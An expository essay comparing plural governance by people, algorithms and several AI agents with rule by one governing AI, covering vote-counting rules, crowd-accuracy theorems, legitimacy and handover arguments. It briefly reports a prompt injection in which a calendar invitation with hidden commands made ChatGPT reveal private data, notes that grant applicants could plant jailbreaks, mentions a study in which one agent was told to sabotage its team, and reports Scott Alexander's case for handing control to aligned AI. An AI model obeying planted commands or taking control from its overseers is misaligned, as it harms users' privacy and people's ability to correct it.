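# Plural governance by people, algorithms and AI agents, compared with a single governing AI

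## What plural governance is and what it is compared with

Plural governance means reaching collective decisions through a combination of people, AI models, bots and fixed algorithms, with no single model in charge. The alternatives are to leave the decision to one very capable AI, or to have people follow its advice. Researchers proposed software that would represent citizens in politics well before anyone could build it. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to "e-democracy" schemes of 2005 and say it was not seriously tested because the technology was too limited. Language models, which are AI systems that read and write ordinary text, have removed much of that limitation because they can fill in a ballot, argue for a position or draft a whole budget.

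*LLM Voting* (2024) uses a Zurich scenario in which the city has 60,000 Swiss francs to divide among 24 projects. People and language models received the same list of projects. Each project costs 5,000 or 10,000 francs, so the city can fund at most half of them.

The residents could simply vote. Or the city could collect everyone's wishes, give them to one AI model and adopt whatever list it returns. That model is a single governor, meaning one AI model whose output is the decision, even if many people gave it input. The city could also ask one model for a recommendation and leave the vote to the residents, who mostly follow it. That model is a single advisor, which recommends while people keep the formal power to decide. Finally, the city could combine residents' votes with input from several companies' models, which cast ballots or estimate what each project would achieve, and use a counting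 rule published in advance to turn all of this into a budget. This is a plural system, a decision procedure that combines several independent participants, who may be people, AI models, bots or algorithms. A residents' vote with no AI is also a plural system, and it is a useful baseline because there is little reason to use a mixture that does worse than the residents alone.

The counting rule, or aggregation rule, can change which projects win even when the ballots are the same. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) describes two rules for this kind of budget. The "utilitarian greedy" rule funds the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out. The "method of equal shares", which the Swiss town of Aarau used in 2023, splits the budget equally among the voters and spends each voter's share only on projects that the voter supported. Suppose 180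 people vote on a budget of 60,000 francs, 120 of them for the same six 10,000-franc projects in the north and 60 for six others in the south. The greedy rule funds all six northern projects and none in the south. Under equal shares, the northern voters hold 40,000 francs between them and the southern voters 20,000, so four northern and two southern projects win.

A plural system differs from a single governor in the last step of the procedure, where the decision is made. A model that has read ten thousand letters from residents still decides alone if nobody can outvote it. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) makes a similar point about AI design in general, that collecting many preferences or producing many outputs can leave one way of seeing the world in place for everyone. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) maps the points in an AI system's development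 at which people could decide collectively how to build it. A city that built its model this way and then obeyed it would be a harder case to classify, but it would still have a single governor, although one with a democratic origin.

The "Pluralistic Agents" process in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues is another hard case. An AI agent interviews the participant and then argues for that person in a group of agents, so the discussion is plural. But the final step is close to a single governor, because another agent, the Policy Writer, redrafts the budget after every round, and its last draft becomes the result without a vote. The Policy Writer and the representatives all run on the same model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. The experiment's "Single AI" process is a single governor, because one model interviews the participant, takes in four mock interviews with invented people and writes a budget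 on its own.

The distinction between an advisor and a governor is even less clear. If residents approve the model's recommended list every year without reading it, the model in effect decides the budget, even though the residents keep their formal power.

### Participants and how they combine

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) lists conversational agents, recommender systems, decision-support systems and autonomous systems among the artificial agents that people now deal with. For governance, whose view a participant brings matters more than what type of system it is. A person brings their own view and lives with the result. A language model can give its own answer, such as an estimate of how many people will use a new bus line. An agent representative speaks, bargains or votes for a particular person, and it fails whenever it departs from that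 person's wishes, even if doing so would improve the budget. A rule-following bot has no view; it might reject any ballot that spends more than 60,000 francs. A scoring algorithm uses a fixed formula to turn data into numbers, for instance to rank streets by accident rate.

Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, point out that an operator can clone, reset or reconfigure AI agents at will, so a few near-duplicates can fill a network that looks diverse. This difference between AI agents and people affects every scheme that counts participants, because fifty agents may contribute only one distinct opinion.

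Participants can combine in three ways. In pooling, each answers separately and an aggregation rule merges the answers, by majority vote or by an average. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, do this with forecasts. Each model gives a probability, and the combined forecast is a weighted average that can give more weight to better or more distinctive models. In discussion, participants see and answer one another before anyone decides. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had four models debate openly for four rounds and then took a majority vote, which is discussion followed by pooling. Division of labour gives different participants different parts of the task. Models might estimate what the projects cost, residents rank them and an algorithm count the ballots. The single advisor is also a division of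 labour, in which the advisor does all the analysis and those it advises hold all the authority.

### Four meanings of "better"

A claim that one arrangement decides better than another can mean at least four things.

Accuracy is how closely a decision or the estimates behind it match the facts. If the city funds a bus line because it expects 1,000 riders a day, the estimate is accurate if about 1,000 people ride it each day.

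Fair representation concerns people whose interests conflict. In the north-south example, no estimate is wrong under either counting rule, but southern voters still have good reason to care which rule the city uses.

Safety covers failure and capture, where capture means that someone gains control of the procedure for their own ends. A single governor with a hidden flaw or a corrupt operator can spoil every budget it handles. Using several models offers some protection if they do not share the flaw, but it also gives an attacker more targets. To test this weakness, Pappu and colleagues told one member of a team to sabotage the team. Anthis and colleagues ran nearly 6,000 simulated deliberations, varying instructions such as how long-winded or cooperative each agent should be, to see whether these instructions gave an agent more influence over the budget.

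Acceptance is whether the people who live under a decision regard it as legitimate. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 German citizens to judge decisions on where to build wind turbines, made either by politicians alone or by politicians with AI support. They distinguished input legitimacy (whether the decision took account of what people want), throughput legitimacy (whether the procedure was fair and transparent) and output legitimacy (whether the decision produced good results). These are all perceptions, and people can accept an unfair procedure or reject a fair one, so a satisfaction score cannot replace a measure of representation.

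The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between instrumental justifications of democracy, which judge a decision method by its outcomes compared with those of other methods, and intrinsic ones, which appeal to values in the method itself. Accuracy and safety are instrumental considerations, while fair representation can be either kind. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* defends a strong form of the intrinsic view, on which a democratic decision is legitimate if the process behind it meets conditions of political and epistemic fairness, with no outside standard for good outcomes. If that is right, a single governor could pick excellent projects every year and still lack legitimacy. An instrumentalist would find this hard to accept, and an experiment could not settle the disagreement.

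### Questions of fact and questions of value

A city can check a forecast of how many people will ride a new bus, but the question of whether a bus line is worth more than a park has no answer that everyone must accept. Psychologists who study groups also distinguish these two kinds of question. Pappu and colleagues study only "intellective" tasks, which have demonstrably correct answers, because a member who is right can then show the others why. The social psychology text from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong likewise distinguishes problems with an objectively correct decision from those without a clear best one.

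The two kinds of question are easy to confuse because they can call for the same arithmetic. In one task, Pappu and colleagues have teams rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. They measure error by adding up how many places each item is from its position in a ranking by NASA experts. Anthis and colleagues also add up differences, in their case between the budget a simulated person wanted and the budget the group produced. They then subtract half the total from 100 to get a similarity score. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent across four priorities and got 25 percent for each, the gaps are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points. These sum to 40, so the similarity is 80. This score measures how close the result came to one person's wishes, so another participant may score 60 on the same budget without anyone having made a mistake.

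When five models give different estimates of bus ridership, at least four of them are wrong, and averaging may cancel some of the error. But when residents disagree about parks and buses, the procedure has to deal with the disagreement itself, and an average can erase a minority's interest altogether. Majority preferences can even run in a circle, with no option that beats all the others. Showing that a panel of models estimates ridership well is therefore no evidence that it should choose between the bus and the park. Most real budgets contain both kinds of question, and a city could sensibly send them to different participants.

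### The best-member test

On questions of fact there remains the matter of what to compare a plural system with. The obvious choice is its average participant, and it is the wrong one. For numerical estimates a pooled answer can never do worse than the average participant, as a matter of algebra. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, give the identity, known as the diversity prediction theorem:

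(error of the average estimate)² = average of the squared individual errors − variance of the estimates

The variance measures how far the estimates spread around their own average. It is never negative, so the left side cannot exceed the average squared error.

Suppose the true ridership is 1,000 a day and three models estimate 1,100, 1,400 and 1,700. Their squared errors are 10,000, 160,000 and 490,000, which average 220,000. The pooled estimate is 1,400, with a squared error of 160,000, and the difference of 60,000 is the variance of the three estimates. The pooled estimate has a lower squared error than the models' average, but it only ties with the middle model, and its error of 400 riders is four times that of the best one. Reia and Fontanari stress that the theorem does not imply that a crowd beats most of its members, let alone all of them.

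The theorem also does not imply that more diversity brings less error, although its minus sign can be misread that way. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) raises this objection to popular arguments for diverse groups. Adding a fourth model that estimates 2,800 riders raises the variance from 60,000 to 412,500, but it raises the average squared error by more, to 975,000, so the pooled estimate is off by 750 instead of 400.

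An advocate of a single governing AI would nominate the strongest model available, so the fair comparison is with that model. The best-member test checks whether the combined decision is more accurate than that of the most accurate single participant. Pappu and colleagues use a slightly easier standard, "strong synergy", which a team reaches if it matches or exceeds its best member, while "weak synergy" requires only beating the average. They express a shortfall as a share of the best member's score, so a team that answers 72 percent of questions correctly when its best member answers 80 percent correctly has a gap of 10 percent.

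The same distinction has other names when people work with AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) call it augmentation when people with AI do better than people alone, and synergy when they do better than both people alone and the AI alone. If doctors diagnose 70 percent of cases correctly, an AI 90 percent and the two together 82 percent, there is augmentation without synergy, and if only accuracy matters, patients would be better off with the AI alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) instead reserves "synergy" for gains that come from the joint process itself, and argues that comparing average performance with and without AI cannot explain why such gains arise.

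The best-member test can be unfair to pooling because often nobody can tell which member is best until the answers are known. A city that cannot distinguish its good models from its bad ones may be wise to pool them, even if one of them would have done better. The test is fairest when it compares the group with the model that had the best record beforehand. Choosing the best model for each question in hindsight sets a standard that no real governor could meet. The test does not apply to questions of value, where no participant can be called the most accurate.

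### What each kind of evidence can show

Arguments and theorems establish what follows from their assumptions, but not whether a real city meets them. A proposed mechanism can show that a design is coherent on paper, but not how people will behave once money depends on it. Benchmark tests measure accuracy on questions with known answers, and do not measure representation or acceptance. Controlled experiments are the best way to isolate a cause, as Yasseri and colleagues note, though they tend to be short and have low stakes. Some use simulated people; Anthis and colleagues do this in part of their work, but do not intend their simulations as accurate forecasts of human behaviour. Pooling many experiments gives steadier averages but can combine different kinds of results. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that putting gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality on a common statistical scale does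 not make them equivalent. Forecasting contests are hard to game because they score answers against events that had not yet happened, but they cover only what can be checked. Systems in use have real stakes and real opponents, but rarely a control group, because a city cannot run the same budget twice. Results about AI also depend on the models available at the time, so a plural system that beat the best model of 2024 may lose to the best model of 2026.

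## The arguments for many decision-makers and for a single AI governor

Advocates of plural governance argue that nobody could check a single governing AI for neutrality, that it would miss much of what people know, and that nobody could stop it if it went wrong. Advocates of a single governor answer that it would be more competent, more consistent and faster, and would end dangerous races between rivals.

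### Neutral rules and opaque models

In *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (February 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, considers putting one AI in charge of an organisation. An organisation could easily do this by pasting its members' written wishes into the model's instructions and giving the model access to the organisation's money and accounts. Buterin expects this to be good enough for many purposes, but objects to it for institutions that have to last.

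He argues that those institutions need credible neutrality, meaning that anyone can easily see from a mechanism's design that it does not favour or disfavour particular people. In a 2020 essay, Buterin had listed four properties that help. The mechanism should not have specific people or outcomes written into it. Its code should be open, and the public should be able to verify that it ran correctly. It should be simple and should not change often. The greedy rule for a city budget does well on all four, since it fits in a sentence and treats every project alike.

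Buterin argues that a language model has none of the four properties. Training leaves it with preferences about particular people and outcomes. Even if a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, nobody can tell from them what the model will favour. Its complexity runs to tens of billions of bits, which Buterin compares to all US law put together. And AI advances so quickly that an organisation would want to replace the model every few months. He concludes that a lasting institution should not use a model as its decision rule. He would rather have AIs compete under a simple rule that people steer.

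The count is a little harsh, because a city could keep the same model for ten years if it accepted an outdated one. The bigger problem is that judges and presidents also do badly on the list, and few people want to replace them with formulas. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider separates deterministic mechanisms, which always turn the same inputs into the same outputs, from nondeterministic ones, which leave room for judgement. In US government, he counts legislative elections and presidential impeachment as deterministic, and Supreme Court decisions and presidential authority as nondeterministic. Working governments always seem to mix the two. Buterin's argument is therefore strong against a model whose decisions are final, but much weaker if a vote can overrule the model.

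Schneider long held that online communities need fixed software at the base, but he now doubts it. He imagines a "constitutional agent", a bot that runs a community according to a document its members wrote and can read. Members could override the bot by a supermajority vote. He thinks such an agent could at least promise credible neutrality, because a careful constitution might offset the biases of the model's training. But members who read the constitution still cannot verify that the agent will follow it.

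Richardson (2025) reports in *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against ‘Naive AI Governance,’ Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative* that Buterin also has a more practical objection. He argues that if an AI hands out money, applicants will fill their applications with jailbreaks, text that gets a model to ignore its instructions. Buterin was responding to an experiment by Eito Miyamura, co-founder of EdisonWatch, which suggested that a calendar invitation with hidden commands could trick ChatGPT into revealing a user's private data.

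People also game systems that have no AI in charge. Schneider says that DAOs, organisations whose members vote on a blockchain, have often suffered "nightmarish gaming and hacking" when they ran on the governance software Aragon. But a trick that works on a single AI governor can win the whole budget, whereas if five models vote, it has to work on at least three of them. If the five models are closely related, though, a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest.

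### Knowledge that is spread among many people

An older argument for leaving decisions with many people comes from a dispute about planned economies. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) recounts the dispute. Ludwig von Mises claimed that without markets in capital goods, planners would have no prices for comparing production plans. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices itself and revise them whenever shortages or surpluses appeared. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) shifted the dispute from whether planners could make these calculations to whether they could obtain the knowledge they needed.

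*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reconstructs Hayek's argument. The facts a planner needs are never all in one mind, and many concern particular circumstances of time and place. A bus driver knows which stop floods in heavy rain, and a shopkeeper knows that the market has moved to Thursdays. Such knowledge often changes too quickly for anyone to collect it centrally and still use it well. Hayek infers that practically everyone has some advantage over everyone else. Society can use that advantage only if it leaves the relevant decisions to that person or makes them with their cooperation. Sending all the knowledge to a central board that then issues orders would not work.

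An AI that reads everything weakens some of these premises. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek objects that a central authority has to rely on statistics, which lump together things whose differences in location or quality may matter for the decision. A language model can read ten thousand letters from residents without first reducing them to a table. Hayek's followers also stress tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents a way around this. Experts' tacit knowledge shows in their decisions, so a language model can learn from those decisions and then put the knowledge into words.

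Other parts of Hayek's argument hold even if the AI is well informed. A model cannot use knowledge that nobody has recorded, and the driver may have no reason to write to the city about the flooded stop. People who know that a model will divide the money have a reason to exaggerate their needs, whereas a buyer who overstates how much they want something has to pay for it. Some knowledge does not exist until people act. A shopkeeper, for example, finds out what customers will pay by changing the price. The 2026 planning study simulates both centralised planning and planning with several centres, but it does not yet give both the same discovery problem, so it cannot test what remains of Hayek's argument.

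Hayek also gives less support to voting than advocates of plural governance might like. He wanted individuals to act on what they know, with prices coordinating them. A citywide vote on bus lines is also a central decision, and a resident's ballot conveys very little of what that resident knows. His argument supports letting each district run its own buses rather than relying on a citywide referendum or a citywide AI. It could even support using many AI agents with local information, though copies of one model would all judge their different facts in the same way.

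### Many perspectives

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues for debate and voting in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that nobody knows in advance which problems a society will face, so nobody can pick the right experts for all of them. A larger and more inclusive group is more likely to contain the perspective a new problem requires. Discussion helps the group find good arguments, and majority voting then corrects some of the remaining errors. A democracy should therefore tend to make better decisions than any small group of rulers, however clever. Landemore relies in part on the Hong-Page theorem, a result about diverse groups of problem-solvers. Mathematicians have criticized the theorem's use in political arguments.

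Landemore was arguing against rule by a few people. A single language model, however, has been trained on far more perspectives than any assembly contains, and it can produce an argument for each of them. This is probably the most serious challenge to her view, because an advocate of a single governor can accept everything she says about diversity and claim that the diversity is now inside the model. Unlike the model, an assembly has members who will lose something under a bad decision and can go on objecting after the majority has lost patience. Landemore's argument does not settle whether this makes the assembly's answers more accurate, which is an empirical question.

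Hodel and Kotut (2025) argue in *AI Has No Rights* that a single system may appear to take in many perspectives but can apply only one of the competing theories of how to combine them. They favour "system pluralism", a range of different AI systems, and propose that people should be affected only by systems they have explicitly approved, though they call this ideal infeasible in practice. Their objection also applies in part to a plural system, which must still use one aggregation rule in the end. A city that counts votes by the greedy rule has rejected equal shares just as firmly as a model might. But southern residents can see which rule kept their projects from being funded and campaign to change it.

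The Plurality programme turns the same theme into a plan for what to build. *How AI Fails Us* (2021), by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, argues that intelligence is social, and that the dominant vision of AI wrongly treats it as something a machine has on its own. According to the paper, this vision leads developers to try to match or replace people, and concentrates power in a small engineering elite. It recommends funding technology that helps people cooperate, and cites Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy projects as successes. Glen Weyl, who co-wrote the paper, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, developed the idea in the book *Plurality* (2024), which promotes technology for collaboration across social differences. Wikipedia and the Taiwanese projects show that software can help large numbers of people agree, but they are not evidence against a single AI governor,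 because nobody tried one on the same problems.

### Concentrated power

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, contrasts two pictures of a safe future. In one, the most trustworthy developers are the first to build a single, extremely powerful AI. In the other, almost everyone has access to many AI models, and safety comes from checks and balances. Naam prefers the second because over-concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to centralise.

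In a good reply under Naam's post, a reader argues that diversity is not automatically good, and that nobody would want a diversity of nuclear and biological weapons. If one careless owner of a powerful AI can do irreparable harm, adding owners increases the danger. Naam's historical examples are also of human rulers, so they may understate the risk of a single governing AI. A dictator needs soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, while an AI that ran the police and the tax office would need very few people. The examples may also overstate the risk, since an AI need not share a dictator's ambitions.

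Naam's plural world also differs from a plural system, since a country could have a thousand competing AI companies and still let one model set its budget. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) credits commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, a view that suits OpenAI's interests as a competitor. Parekh, an investor and newsletter writer, thinks the more likely handover in the next decade is to a few people in the leading AI companies and the governments that regulate them. In the city, a vote among three companies' models therefore protects residents from one company's mistakes, but gives them little protection from an agreement among the three companies.

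### Competence and the right to rule

Defenders of a single governor can agree that concentrated power is dangerous, but argue that the danger comes from rulers' ignorance and selfishness, which an AI might not share. The essayist Scott Alexander argues along these lines in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander separates two ideas that critics treat as one. Successionism is the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at human expense, and almost everyone in AI safety rejects it. Handoverism, which Alexander finds plausible, is the view that people should keep putting human interests first, and that aligned AIs (AIs that reliably want what is good for people) may serve those interests best if they are in control.

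Alexander describes five versions of handing decisions to AI. In "President Claude", an aligned AI wins an election. In "God", people build a godlike AI and satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and Alexander would then "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" (quoted in Teslo, 2026, *Handing over humanity*). This conclusion is hard to dispute on grounds of accuracy, because if the AI knows more than people do and wants what is good for them, their corrections would mostly make its decisions worse. In "Parliament of Angels", each person has an AI representative that votes as that person would after thousands of hours of study. That is a plural system, so Alexander's defence of handing decisions to AI is only partly a defence of a single governor.

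Teslo, a scientist and writer, objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent, or where most of humanity would get to consent. Alexander's whole argument depends on the AI being benevolent, but nobody can yet show that a model is fully aligned. The argument therefore supports handing over control to a kind of AI that people do not know how to recognise.

Some people also expect a handover to AI without wanting one. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this expectation the "silent consensus" of the AI industry. He thinks people share it because they feel the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). This expectation is no reason to think that a single AI governor would decide better.

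The philosopher Jason Brennan makes a general argument for rule by the competent in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that a defendant has a right not to be imprisoned on the verdict of an ignorant or irrational jury, and that elections also impose serious harms by force, though many voters know little about what they are deciding. He concludes that people should prefer epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, if it would produce better results than democracy. He discusses schemes such as extra votes for the well informed and a veto for an expert council, and has human experts in mind. Rule by a very capable AI would avoid the common complaint that such schemes give power to citizens who are already privileged, but it would give a good deal of power to whoever trains the AI.

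David Estlund set out the main reply to the case for epistocracy in *Democratic Authority* (2008), where he breaks that case into three claims. The truth tenet says that some political decisions are better than others. The knowledge tenet says that a few people know better than the rest which decisions those are. The authority tenet says that knowing better entitles them to rule. Estlund accepts the first two, at least for the sake of argument, but rejects the third, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor who is right about a patient's diet may give advice but may not enforce it. In Estlund's view, political power needs a justification that every reasonable (he says "qualified") point of view could accept, and reasonable people will disagree about who is wise.

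The reply applies to AI with little change. Even if residents accept that a model forecasts the effects of every project better than any of them does, they can deny that it may impose its budget, especially since the budget depends partly on value judgments. Advocates of an AI governor can answer by citing Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which holds that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by judging for themselves. But Raz makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and a community's choice of its own direction may well be such a matter.

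Limiting a single AI to advice seems to let people benefit from its competence without being ruled by it, but it may still weaken human control. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) carries the abstract of an essay by the law professor Thomas A. Smith about AI advice that is better than a person's own judgement. Each act of deference to such advice is often rational. Over a career, and in institutions that demand reasons only from those who depart from the recommendation, deference may erode the abilities on which human control depends, leaving an official who has approved thousands of good recommendations poorly prepared to catch a bad one.

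### Consistency and speed

A group can contradict itself even when none of its members does. Suppose three councillors vote on motions to spend more, cut taxes and avoid borrowing. Ana supports the spending and the tax cut, and is willing to borrow. Ben supports the spending but opposes borrowing, so he rejects the tax cut. Carla wants the tax cut and no borrowing, so she rejects the spending. Each councillor's position is consistent, yet all three motions pass by two votes to one, and the city cannot carry them all out. A single governor could check the whole plan before adopting any of it, and could treat similar applications alike.

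The second advantage, consistency, is smaller in practice than it sounds because, as Schneider points out, AI agents vary in their outputs even when given the same prompt. A city could reduce this variation by running the model several times or removing the randomness from its answers. Consistency also carries a safety risk. If one official undervalues applications written in a minority dialect, applicants may do better with another official, but a model with the same bias would apply it to every such application.

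A single governing AI can decide much faster than a referendum, but its advantage over a panel of models is much smaller, because the panel can also vote within seconds. Speed matters most where delay does harm, as in a power failure. When a city is choosing between a park and a bus line, a few months of argument does little harm and may bring out objections that nobody had recorded. A city can also take its time setting its aims and let software carry them out quickly.

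### An end to races between rivals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" in *What is a Singleton?* (2006) for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. Without a higher authority to enforce agreements, rivals often end up in situations none of them wants, such as an arms race. A singleton could enforce those agreements. According to Bostrom, the main drawback is that if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilisation.

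A singleton need not be an AI. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as one, so even if ending races required a singleton, the world's people could still govern it through a plural system. An advocate of a single AI governor must also argue that no human institution could end those races.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) deny that a single world power is necessary. The essay is about the race to build more powerful AI, both between companies and between the United States and China. Landemore and Tang compare this race to a stag hunt, in which hunters who trust one another catch a stag together and those who lose faith settle for a hare. People usually describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

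An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that two companies each gain 4 if both slow down. A company that races gains 2 whatever its rival does, and one that slows down alone gains 0. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 2 from racing. It should therefore slow down whenever *p* is above one half, so trust is enough to end the race. Now suppose instead that a company gains 5 by racing while its rival slows down. Racing then has the higher expected gain at every value of *p*, and only a change in the rewards, such as an enforceable penalty, will stop the race.

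Landemore and Tang therefore ask for assurance, which requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access to their systems, but evaluators who are brought in by the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments. Their argument depends on whether the leaders of these companies and countries prefer a shared slowdown to a lead. A government that expects the winner to dominate permanently is in the prisoner's dilemma, and Bostrom's argument still has force for it.

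### Doubts about mixtures

People who reject a single AI governor can still doubt that mixing people and AI is an improvement. Schneider cites an argument from research at Metagov, a group that studies online governance, that AI probably just moves people's effort from doing the work to managing the bots. If a clerk needs ten minutes to read a proposal and eight to check an AI's summary against it, 500 proposals take 67 hours instead of 83, and somebody still has to maintain the AI. If the clerk stops checking, the AI saves a lot of time, but it has more or less taken over the clerk's part of the decision. Farrell and Shalizi take a compatible view in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), denying that even artificial general intelligence promises a truly post-human bureaucracy.

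Vitalik Buterin, by contrast, proposed in February 2026 giving voters personal AI agents, because people lack the attention for all the decisions a DAO puts to them (Live Bitcoin News, *Vitalik Buterin Says DAOs Struggle With Human Attention Scarcity*). The proposal works only if supervising an agent takes less attention than voting.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) opposes handover, but he finds every alternative he knows of either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. If he is right, a plural system that included such AIs might eventually give way to rule by one of them. Evidence that mixtures decide well today would not refute him, because his claim is about stability.

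### Which claims can be tested

No experiment can show whether being right gives someone a right to rule, or whether institutions ought to be credibly neutral. Nobody can test a fully aligned AI until there is a way to recognise one. Evidence can help answer many of the other questions in this debate.

| Claim | A possible test | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| A diverse group decides better than one excellent model | Compare both on questions with known answers, choosing the model by its earlier record | Accuracy |
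| Residents know things that a model with all the records misses | Compare the model's forecasts with and without residents' input | Accuracy |
| Agent representatives vote as a well-informed person would | Compare an agent's ballot with the person's own ballot after long study | Fair representation |
| A single governor treats like cases alike | Submit the same application many times, changing only irrelevant details | Fair representation |
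| One manipulated model loses more money than a panel does | Hide commands in funding applications and count the losses | Safety |
| Following good advice erodes judgement | Withdraw the advisor after some months and test people alone | Safety |
| Assurance can stop a race | Vary verification in experimental games, and study past arms agreements | Safety |
| People reject an AI's authority even when it is more accurate | Tell people how accurate each procedure is and let them choose | Acceptance |
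| Mixtures only shift work to managing bots | Count the hours people spend before and after | Cost |

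## When pooled judgments are more accurate than the best single judge

Suppose the city wants to know whether a new bus line will carry at least 1,000 riders a day. Eleven voters, who could be residents or AI models, each answer yes or no, and each is right 70 percent of the time on questions like this. A single governor is right 95 percent of the time. Whether the eleven can be more accurate than the governor depends on how independent their errors are and on how the city combines their answers.

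### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) assumes that one of two answers is correct whatever the group decides, and that the group decides by majority vote. It also assumes that every voter has the same probability *p*, above one half, of being right, and that voters' errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong gives no information about whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

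For an odd number *n* of voters, that chance is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which *k* of the *n* voters are right, so each term is the probability that exactly *k* of them are right. With eleven voters who each have a 70 percent chance of being right, the terms for six to eleven right votes add up to 92.2 percent.

Two extra voters can change the result only if the first eleven split six to five. They correct a wrong majority if both are right, and overturn a correct one if both are wrong. When *p* is above one half, corrections are more common, so the chance of a correct decision rises, by 1.6 percentage points in going from eleven voters to thirteen. When *p* is below one half, overturning a correct majority is more common, and a larger group does worse.

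Together, the eleven voters are 22 points more accurate than any one of them, but still almost three points less accurate than the governor. Fifteen such voters would practically tie with it, and seventeen would beat it with 96 percent accuracy. In theory, enough mediocre voters can beat any governor that sometimes makes mistakes, but whether they do in practice depends on whether their errors are independent.

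### When voters share their errors

A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that votes usually have common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of thinking. Residents who read the same mistaken report about ridership will tend to be wrong together, even if they never meet. Models trained on much the same text will also tend to make the same errors.

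Suppose that on 30 percent of questions all eleven voters copy one shared signal, such as a consultant's report, which is itself right 70 percent of the time. On the remaining questions they judge independently. Each voter is still right 70 percent of the time, but the majority's chance of being right falls to

0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.922 = 0.855

Adding voters improves accuracy only on the questions where nobody copies. Even if the majority were always right on those, its overall accuracy would be 0.21 + 0.70 = 0.91, so the group can no longer match the governor, however many voters it adds.

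A common way to express this loss is the effective number of votes, the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much. If every pair of voters has correlation *r*, the average of *n* votes has 1 + (n − 1)r times the variance it would have if they were independent. The effective number is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In the copying example, *r* is 0.3, so the eleven voters count as 11/4, or 2.75, effective votes. Adding voters raises this number, but it always stays below 1/*r*, or about 3.3. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, apply this formula to teams of language models. In one audit of AI judges, nine models counted as about two effective votes.

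The formula describes variance, so the effective number of voters does not determine how often the majority is right. Three independent voters at 70 percent reach only 78.4 percent, yet the eleven copying voters, with fewer than three effective votes, reach 85.5 percent. If each voter instead decides separately whether to follow the consultant's report, and does so about 55 percent of the time, any two voters still have a correlation of 0.3 and the effective number is still 2.75. But when the report is wrong, each voter is now right only about 32 percent of the time, and the majority is usually wrong too. The eleven then reach about 73 percent. A very large group would reach only 70 percent, because its majority would be right exactly when the report was.

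Correlation between advisers can even make their majority vote more accurate. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, describe a panel of three advisers, each right 70 percent of the time, with a correlation of about 0.52. All three are right on half the questions, two are right on 30 percent and none on the remaining 20 percent. The majority is right 80 percent of the time, slightly more than the 78.4 percent for independent advisers, because a lone correct adviser is never outvoted by the other two. Knowing only the correlation and each adviser's accuracy is therefore not enough to work out how accurate the majority is.

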